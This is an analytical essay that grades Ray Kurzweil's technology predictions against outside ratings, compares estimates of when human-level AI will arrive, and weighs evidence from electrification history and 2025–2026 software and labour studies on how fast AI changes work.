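Some of the marks Kurzweil gave his own predictions are hard to dispute. He predicted that people would mainly use portable computers, and laptops outsold desktops worldwide for the first time in 2008. Other marks are generous, such as the one for his prediction that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To get close, he counted the phone, camera and music player in someone's pockets and the computer and printer on the desk. He expected the total to pass twelve soon because processors were getting several cores, and he counted each core as a computer. He also marked himself correct for predicting that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and his evidence included a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets.

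Even the number of predictions is uncertain. In January 2010 Kurzweil told the blogger Michael Anissimov that the same book contained 108 predictions, and that 102 of them (94 per cent) were correct or essentially correct. By October he had found 39 more predictions and his score had fallen to 86 per cent. He told Fortune (2017) that 86 per cent were correct and 78 per cent "exactly to the year", which roughly matches his report. AI for Good, a United Nations platform, quotes him as saying that 86 per cent were correct to the year, which would count the predictions that came true late as on time.

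### What outside raters found

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. He recruited volunteers to rate them through Less Wrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, and a futurology board on Reddit. Nine volunteers rated statements in random order on a five-point scale from true to false, making 531 ratings in total. One of them rated all 172. Another group, on a volunteering site called Youtopia, chose which statements to rate, so its results are less reliable. Armstrong later repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019.

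| Raters and target year | Statements | True or weakly true | False or weakly false | Could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine volunteers, 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% | 11% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% | about 13% |
| 34 volunteers, 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% | 10% |

Predictions that came true late explain little of the gap between 86 and 42 per cent. Armstrong told the volunteers to accept anything that had come true by 2011, which covers most of what Kurzweil called essentially correct. The larger difference is in how they interpreted the predictions. Armstrong asked his volunteers to consider what someone in 1999 would have understood by "routinely" or "most", and whether that person could have profited from believing the prediction. He also told them not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt. Kurzweil tended to look for a reading that fitted the world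 of 2010.

The way Armstrong divided the text raised Kurzweil's score in some places and lowered it in others. Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half credit for a forecast that had failed. But where one wrong idea ran through several sentences, each sentence counted as a separate miss. Kurzweil could also object that the amateur volunteers may not have known what was already on sale.

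The lower score for 2019 partly reflects a stricter rule. In Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil’s 1999 predictions for 2019*, a prediction had to be true in 2019 itself, with no extra years allowed. Still, the volunteers judged about half the statements plainly false, and the five on which they all agreed were all false. Armstrong suspected that most people's predictions from 1999 would have done much worse. He may be right, but there are no written forecasts from most people to compare with Kurzweil's.

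Without such a comparison, a percentage says little about skill. Dan Luu, a programmer who graded several futurists, gave Kurzweil 7 per cent on a different list of predictions, taken from Wikipedia. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent and the economist Bryan Caplan 100 per cent. Caplan's method is to bet against other people's bold predictions, so he mostly has to say that nothing dramatic will happen. One way to allow for difficulty is to give a correct prediction more credit the less likely it seemed beforehand:

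credit for a hit, in bits = log₂(1/p)

Here p is the probability that a well-informed reader would have given the event when the forecaster made the prediction. A correct prediction scores one bit if p was one in two, about ten bits if p was one in a thousand, and almost nothing if the event was already nearly certain. A full score would also subtract for misses, but that requires the forecaster to state probabilities, and Kurzweil usually doesn't.

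### The computers that disappeared

In *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), the science journalist John Rennie discussed a prediction Kurzweil made in a February 2005 talk. Kurzweil had said that by 2010 computers would disappear, becoming small enough to embed in clothing and surroundings, and devices would write images directly on the retina to produce full-immersion virtual reality.

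The prediction failed on a strict reading, because computers still sat on desks in 2010 and hardly anyone had images written on their retinas. It came true in the looser sense that phones and tablets had taken over many jobs people once did on a computer. But Rennie points out that this shift had already begun when Kurzweil spoke in 2005. Microsoft had sold pocket and tablet versions of Windows since the start of the decade, the BlackBerry smartphone had come out in 2002, and many people in the audience may have had such a device with them. The looser prediction was therefore already close to certain, and Kurzweil deserves almost no credit for it.

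Kurzweil could have made a useful forecast between these readings, for example that by a certain year Americans would spend more time online on phones than on other computers. In 2005 that forecast would have had a real chance of being wrong, and anyone could have checked it later.

Kurzweil defended some failed predictions by changing their scope. In January 2010 he told Anissimov that many if not most new semiconductors were three-dimensional chips, as he had predicted. Rennie replied that such chips were a niche product. In his October report, Kurzweil limited the claim to chips for image sensors and tiny mechanical devices, and quoted analysts who expected the main kind of stacked chip to reach only 6 per cent of the semiconductor market by 2015. He still said that three-dimensional chips were in common use.

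Rennie is too hard on Kurzweil's 1990 forecast of a public internet. He notes that by 1987 the French had almost three million terminals for their Minitel network, which they used to buy train tickets and chat with strangers, so nobody had to imagine an online society. But the newspaper article he cites for that number also reported that the same vision had "proved illusory" in the United States. A well-informed American would have thought success there uncertain, so Kurzweil deserves some credit for predicting it.

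### Where the hits and misses fall

| Kind of prediction | Hits | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Laptops overtaking desktops | A brain's worth of computing for $4,000 by 2019; chips made of carbon nanotubes |
| AI | A computer beating the world chess champion by 1998; wide use of neural networks | Self-driving cars by 2009 |
| Biotechnology and nanotechnology | Cheaper reading of DNA | Life expectancy rising by more than a year per year from about 2011 |
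| Social adoption | Continuing disputes about privacy; a continuing underclass | Virtual reality as an ordinary way to meet people; software doing most of the teaching |

Kurzweil's hardware predictions should be his best, since he has a curve to base them on, but he often got the level of performance wrong. He predicted that by 2019 a machine costing $4,000 in 1999 dollars would perform 20 million billion calculations a second, his estimate for the brain. An Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 performed about 11 trillion, or 1,800 times fewer. Graphics cards did more arithmetic for the money, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

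Kurzweil had also predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 million billion operations a second by 2009. The fastest at the end of 2010 had about an eighth of that speed, and IBM planned to start one that fast in 2012. If speed doubles every year, being three years late is the same error as being eight times too slow, and Kurzweil describes the error in years.

A reader who returned to Armstrong's results in 2020 thought Kurzweil had done much better on software than on hardware or biology. Speech recognition, live captions and translation apps had worked well for only a few years by then, and the reader doubted that anyone could have predicted them by extending the methods of 1999. If this impression is right, though it isn't based on a count, Kurzweil did best in a field where he relied on judgement and worst in one where he had a curve to extend. That would reflect well on him but not on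 his method.

Kurzweil's forecasts for biology have slipped. In 2001 he expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. Luu found that by 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029, and in the 2025 lecture he gave about 2032, about 21 years later than his original forecast.

Kurzweil's worst predictions about social adoption concern virtual reality. The five statements that Armstrong's volunteers unanimously rejected were all about simulated presence or touch, including the claim that people would often prefer virtual contact even with a partner in the same room. Kurzweil also predicted that by 2019 most business meetings and most contact between teachers and pupils would take place at a distance. Both predictions were false that year and briefly became true in 2020 because of the pandemic. The technology had been good enough for some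 time, but people had preferred to meet in person.

### The 2029 date

Kurzweil's record alone would suggest that human-level AI will arrive later than 2029. If his predictions are usually a decade early, it would arrive in 2039. If things usually take twice as long as he expects, the thirty years he allowed in 1999 become sixty, and the date becomes 2059. Recent evidence about AI suggests a date earlier than 2039 or 2059.

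METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the hardest tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of a few minutes. METR (2026) estimates that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. In the spring of 2026, it estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

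A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the distance from there to tasks that take a person a year is:

log₂(2,000/16) ≈ 7 doublings

Seven doublings at 131 days each would take two and a half years, ending in autumn 2028. At seven months each, METR's earlier estimate, they would end in spring 2030. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, says the recent pace suggests a median of three years until human-level AI, although its author expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Kurzweil's date is close to all of these estimates.

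The calculation assumes that the line continues beyond the range METR can now measure. METR warns that its present tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because a model that completes nearly all of them could have almost any longer horizon. The choice of tasks also affects estimates below that level. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, although neither model had changed. METR also warns in its running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that new models may wait some time for a measurement or never get one. Even a model that reached a year-long horizon would fail at half its year-long tasks, so it would not yet be dependable.

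Progress on another test has been even faster. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI models scored under 1 per cent. In September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model.

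### Why the scores do not settle it

The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the figure to compare with other companies' models, and says it is not claiming that Astra is human-level AI. Both scores are valid. People solve puzzles with pencil and paper, so it isn't cheating to give a model good tools for keeping notes. But if engineers had to design those tools before the model could do well, some of the intelligence may have come from the engineers. The 99.9 per cent score will matter to an employer who only wants the work done, while the lower score is more relevant to whether the model could manage in an unfamiliar setting with nobody to prepare it.

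A benchmark also needs tasks with a clear goal and an answer that someone can grade, and much professional work has neither. An architect, for example, has to find out what the client wants, notice when the client and the planning office disagree, and deal with the consequences of the design after the building is finished. A system could outperform people on every part of this work that can be tested and still be a poor architect.

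Human-level AI is also a claim about a whole range of abilities, so the weakest ones matter most. An average of 90 per cent over ten abilities could mean full marks on nine and zero on the last, which might be learning from a mistake made the previous week. It would be better evidence than a high average if test designers repeatedly failed to invent new tasks that ordinary people find easy and machines find hard. Designers did invent such tasks in March 2026, and the gap between people and machines had narrowed greatly within six months.

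Forecasters who have seen the same scores still disagree. In July 2026 the community on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, forecast a weak form of general AI for August 2028 and a stronger one for October 2032. In June the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people forecast, published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree human-level AI existed before 2100. Assuming it did arrive by then, the experts' median date was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, was 2047. The experts' two answers together imply only about a 40 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2050.

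Part of the gap comes from definitions. The institute requires a system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is a demanding test, since falling short in one occupation would delay the date. But Metaculus's stronger version also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, which the institute's doesn't, and Metaculus forecasters still expect that version to be met almost two decades sooner. The two groups must therefore also disagree about how fast AI will improve.

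Kurzweil's date of 2029 falls between the two Metaculus dates. Most researchers considered it eccentric when he first gave it in 1999, but they no longer do. He is likely to be right by his old standard, the Turing test, though he could still lose the bet with Kapor because of its detailed rules. Expertise in thousands of fields is much harder to judge, and a dispute over whether AI has reached it could easily continue past 2029.

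### The critics' record

Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the United States and expected it to level off near 72 per cent of the population, but it later passed 90 per cent. This should have been an easy case, because use could not exceed 100 per cent and he had data from the years of fastest growth. His estimates for computing should therefore be given very wide margins of error.

Quiggin's 2005 judgements have proved more accurate. Computing has continued to change much faster than transport. Cars and airliners are no faster now, although driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities. His low opinion of recent biotechnology was defensible as a description of the past, but it would have been a poor guide to 2020, when companies made messenger RNA vaccines that went on to save a great many lives. One firm designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic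 sequence, which fits Kurzweil's idea of biology as an information technology. Testing it on people took most of the year, as Quiggin might have expected.

Experts who forecast AI's test results have recently erred in the opposite direction from Kurzweil. The Forecasting Research Institute says that benchmark results in 2026 suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that its team's own forecast was also too low. The team measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task it can do when it has to answer at once, without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted a horizon of about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes in 2026. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all their tasks, but their forecast was only a few months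 old and was wrong by about three years.

Kurzweil was most clearly too early in predicting what people would choose to do, such as meeting in virtual reality, while the experts underestimated how soon AI models would improve on a test. A forecaster could correct for both errors by expecting capabilities sooner than the experts do and changes in habits later than Kurzweil does.

Few of Kurzweil's critics have made forecasts as easy to check as his, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2020) has. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions meant to temper what he saw as irrational exuberance about AI, robots and space travel, and he promised to review them every New Year's Day for 32 years. Like Kurzweil, he grades his own predictions, but he does so every year, which gives him a chance to learn from mistakes sooner.

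### Do forecasters predict their own rescue?

Critics often suggest that Kurzweil's dates reflect his age more than his curves. The idea goes back to Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Brooks, her colleague there, she collected public predictions of when people would be able to download their minds into computers. In a 1993 talk she compared each date with the year its author would turn seventy, and the two matched. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, the writer Kevin Kelly (2007) proposed a general law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, that most favourable predictions about future technology fall just within the predictor's lifetime.

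Maes never wrote up the talk or kept the data. Kelly collected predictions of the singularity and found that about half fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming everyone would live to 100. This is weak support for Maes's claim, since a young forecaster with seventy years to live will often have good reasons to name a date within that time.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They used 55 predictions of human-level AI for which they could estimate how long the predictor would live. Only 12 (22 per cent) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, about as many as one would expect if the dates were spread evenly over half a century. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* compared predictors' ages with how long they thought AI would take. If everyone predicted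 AI for the end of their own life, old people would give much shorter waits than young ones, and the correlation would be close to −1. It was −0.017, practically zero.

Armstrong and Sotala did find a different pattern. About a third of expert predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made, and an even larger share of amateur predictions did the same. A date in that range is close enough to interest people but too distant to be tested soon. Quiggin's joke that superhuman AI is 20 years away, like fusion power, matches this pattern well. Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 does not, because he has kept the same date for 27 years.

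The law might still hold for technologies that would save the forecaster's life. AI Impacts considers this plausible for mind uploading, which Maes had studied, and points out that human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from death. Kurzweil, born in 1948, will be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. He has kept both of those dates as he has aged, but he has moved his date for medicine that adds more than a year of life per year. He would have been 63 when it arrived on his 2001 forecast, and he would be 84 on his latest one. One man's forecasts can't confirm a law. His wish to live doesn't make the medical forecast wrong, but it is a good reason to check it against the evidence with particular care.

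## How fast new capabilities change work and daily life

Kurzweil's worst predictions were about what people would do with technology that already worked. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the spread of a technology, more than its invention, sets the pace of change, but a few failed predictions about virtual reality are weak evidence for it. A better test is to measure how long people took to benefit much from a technology that plainly worked. Historians have done this carefully for the electric motor. There are many more measurements for AI, but they cover less than four years.

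### Shafts, belts and motors

In the 1880s most American factories ran on one steam engine or water wheel. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Devine (1983) describes the drawbacks in *From Shafts to Wires*. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running, and if the engine broke down the whole factory could stop. The machines also had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work would have flowed better in another order.

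Manufacturers began driving machinery with electricity around 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a motor and left the shafts and belts alone. During the 1890s some gave each group of machines its own motor and a much shorter shaft. A few firms went further before 1900 and put a motor on every machine, but this became usual only in the 1920s.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive power | Growth in output per hour over the previous ten years |
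|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 1.4% a year |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 1.3% a year |
| 1919 | 53% | 1.1% a year |
| 1929 | 78% | 5.6% a year |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors went from supplying almost none of the power in factories to supplying more than half, but output per hour grew no faster than before. Over the next decade, output per hour grew about five times as fast. These growth rates are calculated from a productivity index that Devine reprints.

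Replacing the steam engine achieved so little because fuel or electricity made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a typical product. Driving machines in groups usually saved 20 to 25 per cent of the coal, which cut total costs by less than 1 per cent. The larger gains came from rearranging the factory to suit the work. Without the shafts, owners could also run cranes overhead and extend a building without stopping production. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same machines and workers, though he had co-founded a company that made motors and may have overstated the gain.

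Owners had good reasons to wait. Few wanted to scrap shafts and engines that still worked, so the new layouts appeared mostly in new buildings. Giving each machine its own motor also required five to seven times as much motor capacity, because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load. Engineers were still arguing about the best arrangement in 1926, and one shoe factory in Maine kept its overhead shafts until 1962.

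The timing alone doesn't prove that motors caused the boom of the 1920s, because factories were also adopting assembly lines and new limits on immigration gave owners a reason to economise on labour. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) makes a more direct comparison of plants in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Those that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those that did not. Average wages rose too, but workers' share of income fell. So some owners gained well before the national figures improved, and an average over all factories can hide those early gains.

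Part of the long delay from 1883 to the 1920s was also time spent inventing and improving the technology. The earliest motors usually had less than one horsepower. The alternating-current motor, which was cheaper and needed little attention, went on sale in the 1890s, and the steam turbines that made power stations cheap to run became the main source of electricity only around 1917. Makers of machine tools had to redesign products they had built for belts and pulleys. The history supports the claim that a working technology can take decades to deliver its benefits, but it doesn't separate the time people took to adapt from the time engineers took to finish developing the technology.

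Electricity also reached homes slowly. According to the economic historian Paul David (1990), only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light in 1899, and even in towns only 8 per cent did. About a third of homes had electricity by 1920 and two-thirds by 1930. David also pointed out that electric dynamos were a common sight in 1900, but their effect did not yet show in the productivity statistics.

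### What the 2026 figures count

AI has spread much faster by some measures but not by others. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. The number doubled three times in under two years and reached about a tenth of humanity. But it includes both people who ask for one recipe and programmers who use the system all day, so it doesn't measure how much each person uses ChatGPT.

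In US Census Bureau surveys, the share of businesses that said they used AI rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to about 22 per cent in July 2026. Both surveys asked the same question. Older Census figures are lower partly because the bureau used to ask a narrower question, so comparing them with the newer ones would exaggerate the growth.

Workers report much more AI use than firms do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites surveys in which close to half of American workers had adopted AI. Only a fifth of firms use it, partly because a company with 50,000 employees and a shop with five each count as one firm. Some employees also use a chatbot without the knowledge of the person who fills in the survey for their firm.

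In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 37 per cent of firms reported that AI had affected their earnings, about the same share as a year before. This figure can exceed the Census Bureau's figure for AI use because McKinsey surveys many large companies, while the Bureau surveys businesses of every size. The flat share is some evidence, though not strong, that AI use has grown faster than profit from it. The survey question only counts whether AI had any effect on earnings, so a company whose gain went from small to large would not change the percentage.

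The same gap between use and results appears in programming. According to data on 160,000 developers released with *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), AI writes an estimated 29 per cent of Python functions (small blocks of code) in the United States. Yet the researchers estimate that it has raised developers' output, measured by contributions to online projects, by only 3.6 per cent. If both figures are right, most of the AI-written code replaced code that people would have written themselves. AI could still have saved them time, which they may have spent on work that does not appear online.

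### A company that doubled its output

Programming is the best place to look for fast change, because AI does it well and software firms keep detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a public target for engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed within twelve months. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which colleagues normally check before adding it. The company encouraged experiments and did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues treat its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

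The records studied by He and colleagues cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To find out how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI tools with the change over the same months among co-workers whose use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is a gain of 46 per cent at the level of use reached in April 2026. The gain was about 12 per cent when a developer started and grew with practice.

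The exact size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools, and more productive people may have used them more. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of just 14 and 18 per cent, and neither was statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods underestimate an effect that builds up over time. The developers don't seem to have inflated their output by splitting work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

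AI appeared to help the company's developers less with old code, much as a new technology can help less in an old factory. In projects begun since 2022, AI use raised a developer's output by about 44 per cent. In older projects the estimate was 12 per cent, too imprecise to rule out no gain. Newer projects also used more modern programming languages, so age may not be the only reason for the difference.

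The extra work piled up at the review stage. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company responded mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers also commented less and more often simply approved. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which is reassuring, but a badly designed program can run for years before its design causes problems.

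Here a firm reorganised an important part of its work in less than a year, whereas factory owners who wanted to do the same had to move machines and often put up a new building. This is a reason to expect faster change in software, at least where managers want it and the codebase is young.

### From code to software that people use

A pull request is still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work past that stage, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared the two at each stage of production.

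With all the tools in use, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, made 180 per cent more commits (saved batches of changes) and worked on 50 per cent more projects. But releases, the finished versions that users can install, rose by only 30 per cent. Comparing the earlier figures with releases is slightly unfair. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the most independent agents, which cannot release software. Without those agents, commits still rose by 140 per cent.

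Demirer and colleagues blame the human work that remains, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to build. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. This means that people can replace very little of one with more of the other. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights, shows how severe this is:

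output = [(code⁻³ + human work⁻³) / 2]^(−1/3)

If code and human work both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling the code while human work stays the same raises output by 21 per cent. Multiplying the code by 2.8, the measured increase in commits, raises output by 24 per cent, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 per cent. Output can grow further only if people do more of the human work or AI takes some of it over.

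The released software did not attract many more users either. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has increased since 2025, most sharply at Apple and in Google's store for Chrome, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. A larger share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover good ones. The hours people have for apps also limit total use, and better programming can't remove that limit.

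This is good evidence that faster coding has not yet produced equally faster change for customers. But it leaves out the software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be. The elasticity also reflects how teams worked during the study. The company that He and colleagues studied got around its bottleneck by letting AI review what AI had written, and the elasticity would rise if many firms did that successfully.

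### The dispute over young workers

If AI had already changed the economy deeply, the effect should be visible in employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined monthly payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for many American employers, and found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in their sample of 3.5 to 5 million workers rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, it rose by about 4 per cent.

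Workers aged 22 to 25 were the exception. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed jobs, such as programming and customer service, and grew by about 10 per cent in less exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore say that employment in the exposed jobs was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). More than half of that gap comes from the fall in exposed jobs, and the rest from the growth in less exposed ones. A year earlier, the gap was 15 per cent. The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and it appeared in jobs where people mostly use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

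Iscenko and Millet (2026) called an earlier version of this diagnosis flawed. One rival explanation is that firms cut back on hiring because interest rates rose steeply in 2022. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that higher rates affect employment in general but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, propose a more troublesome alternative explanation, working from home. Managers find it harder to train and supervise beginners they rarely meet, so remote work gives firms a reason to prefer experienced people. The jobs people can do from home are also largely the ones AI can help with, and the two kinds of exposure have a rank correlation of 0.77 across occupations.

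Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They compared occupations two standard deviations apart in exposure to AI or to remote work. Taken separately, greater exposure to each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms that had actually advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also hired a smaller share of juniors later.

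Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the junior share of hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed. That timing supports the view that remote work, rather than AI, started the decline. But the same article suggests that remote work may have prepared the way for AI by splitting office jobs into separate tasks that a machine could take on. If so, remote work and AI would be stages of one process, and it would be misleading to calculate a separate share of the blame for each.

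Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the gap they found persists when they account for remote work, and that it kept widening until June 2026. Lambert and Schindler can't explain the latest widening because their data end in 2025, and they say their results don't rule out strong effects of AI on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that part of the gap predates generative AI. The gap also shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured a causal effect of AI.

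The evidence from before 2025 suggests that remote work was a large part of the cause. AI is a more plausible cause of the later widening, because most of the move to remote work was over by then. If AI caused even that part, it affected one group of workers within a few years, while most experienced workers in the same jobs noticed no change in their employment. A single figure for how long AI takes to spread would describe neither group well.

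### Cheap computing and steady growth

All of this evidence is about the short term. In a 2005 blog post, Quiggin considered what exponential progress in computing would do to an economy over decades, and argued that the effect depends on demand. He accepted that Moore's law might continue and described two possible results. Computers might go on doing much the same things at almost no cost, in which case their contribution to economic growth would fade to nothing. Or digital methods might replace older ones in more and more industries, which would then improve as fast as computers do. By his account, this had already happened in communications, where technical progress rose from 4 or 5 per cent a year to about 70 per cent around 1990 for whatever people could send in digital form.

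The difference depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how strongly people respond to lower prices. If the elasticity is 1, a 1 per cent fall in price leads people to buy about 1 per cent more, so their total spending stays the same. As computing gets cheaper, total spending on it rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. As with steam power, computing's contribution to growth depends on the size of the sector. It is roughly computing's share of spending multiplied by the yearly fall in its price.

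Suppose computing takes 3 per cent of spending and its price falls by 30 per cent a year. It then adds 0.9 percentage points to growth. After ten years, the price is 2.8 per cent of its starting level. As long as computing's share of spending stays small, that share is multiplied by the price ratio, 0.028, raised to the power of 1 minus the elasticity.

| Elasticity of demand | Computing's share of spending after ten years | Contribution to yearly growth by then |
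|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | about 0.15 points |
| 1 | 3% | 0.9 points |
| 1.3 | 8.7% | about 2.6 points |

Computing power per dollar has grown by the same amount in all three rows, about 35-fold. With an elasticity of 1, the economy would grow at a steady rate even if Kurzweil's exponential curve continued indefinitely. His price-performance chart therefore cannot show by itself that economic life will speed up. His forecast also requires people to keep finding so many new uses for cheap computing that they spend a growing share of their income on it.

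Quiggin calls steady growth a knife-edge, because only an elasticity of exactly 1 produces it forever. But the contribution would stay between half and double its starting value for ten years if the elasticity were between about 0.8 and 1.2, and for forty years if it were between about 0.95 and 1.05. Quiggin suggests one reason the elasticity might stay close to 1. Steady improvement in weather forecasts takes exponential growth in computing, and many other problems may eventually become like that.

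In 2005 he thought the elasticity was a little above 1. Kurzweil's account implies the same, since he says that falling prices bring in enough customers to raise the industry's total revenue. If the elasticity were 1.3 for another ten years, the simple formula implies that computing would reach about a quarter of all spending and add more than 7 percentage points a year to economic growth. The formula is no longer accurate at that size, but the economy would clearly be growing much faster than any rich country's does now. Even then, growth could approach the pace of progress in computing but never become infinite, because computing can't take up more than all spending.

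AI could raise or lower the elasticity. The company that He and colleagues studied increased its spending on one AI tool from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, which suggests strong demand for more. But developers were also switching to it from another tool, and they had no set budget. Demirer and colleagues' figure of 0.25 is evidence for a low elasticity. If people can do little with extra code unless they also do more human work, then code's share of the cost of software soon falls as code gets cheaper. But this applies to software as it is made now. It leaves out the new things people might do with code once it costs almost nothing, which would determine whether Quiggin's economy speeds up.

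### The wires are already there

Some people expect AI to spread faster than electricity did because most of the infrastructure already exists. In 1909, 64 per cent of the motor capacity in American factories ran on electricity that the factories generated themselves, so a firm that wanted motors often had to build a power plant first. AI companies have to build data centres and find power for them, but when ChatGPT appeared, its users already had phones, computers and internet connections.

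The Census figures put the share of firms using AI at 18 per cent in November 2025 and 22 per cent in July 2026. If that share follows a logistic S-curve and nearly all firms eventually use AI, it would reach half around the end of 2029, a little over three years after the July survey. Electric motors took about ten years to cover the same part of their curve. The 2029 date is uncertain because it rests on only two rounded figures, and rounding alone could make it more than a year too early. Still, the gap is large enough that AI is probably spreading faster than electric motors did.

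The comparison overstates how far AI has spread, though, because the two shares count different things. A motor counted towards the share of factory power in proportion to the machinery it could drive, while a firm counts as using AI if one employee drafts letters with it. A closer equivalent would be the share of a firm's work that depends on AI, which the Census question doesn't measure. Existing infrastructure also removes only some of the old delays. A company doesn't have to wait for a connection, but it may still have a twenty-year-old program that nobody fully understands, a review process designed for slower work, and managers who have not decided what to do with the extra code.

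Three years after manufacturers first used electric motors, about 250 motors of the best new model were running in the United States. Nobody could have learned from them how long it would take to redesign a factory, because hardly anyone had tried. There is much more evidence about AI at the same stage, including from firms that have already reorganised. Most of the detailed evidence comes from software, where the tools work best and the workers like new tools, and it shows that a determined company can change quickly. There are no comparable records from hospitals, builders and tax offices, whose old systems are often harder to replace than old code.

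## Whether AI could break the historical pattern

In all the cases that support forecasting from present use, people did the inventing, adapting and installing, so a technology spread no faster than people could do that work. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, for example. AI may do some of this work itself. A model can already write code that connects it to a company's old programs, and it can help researchers build its successor. If AI takes over enough of the work, the history of electricity is a poor guide to how fast AI will spread.

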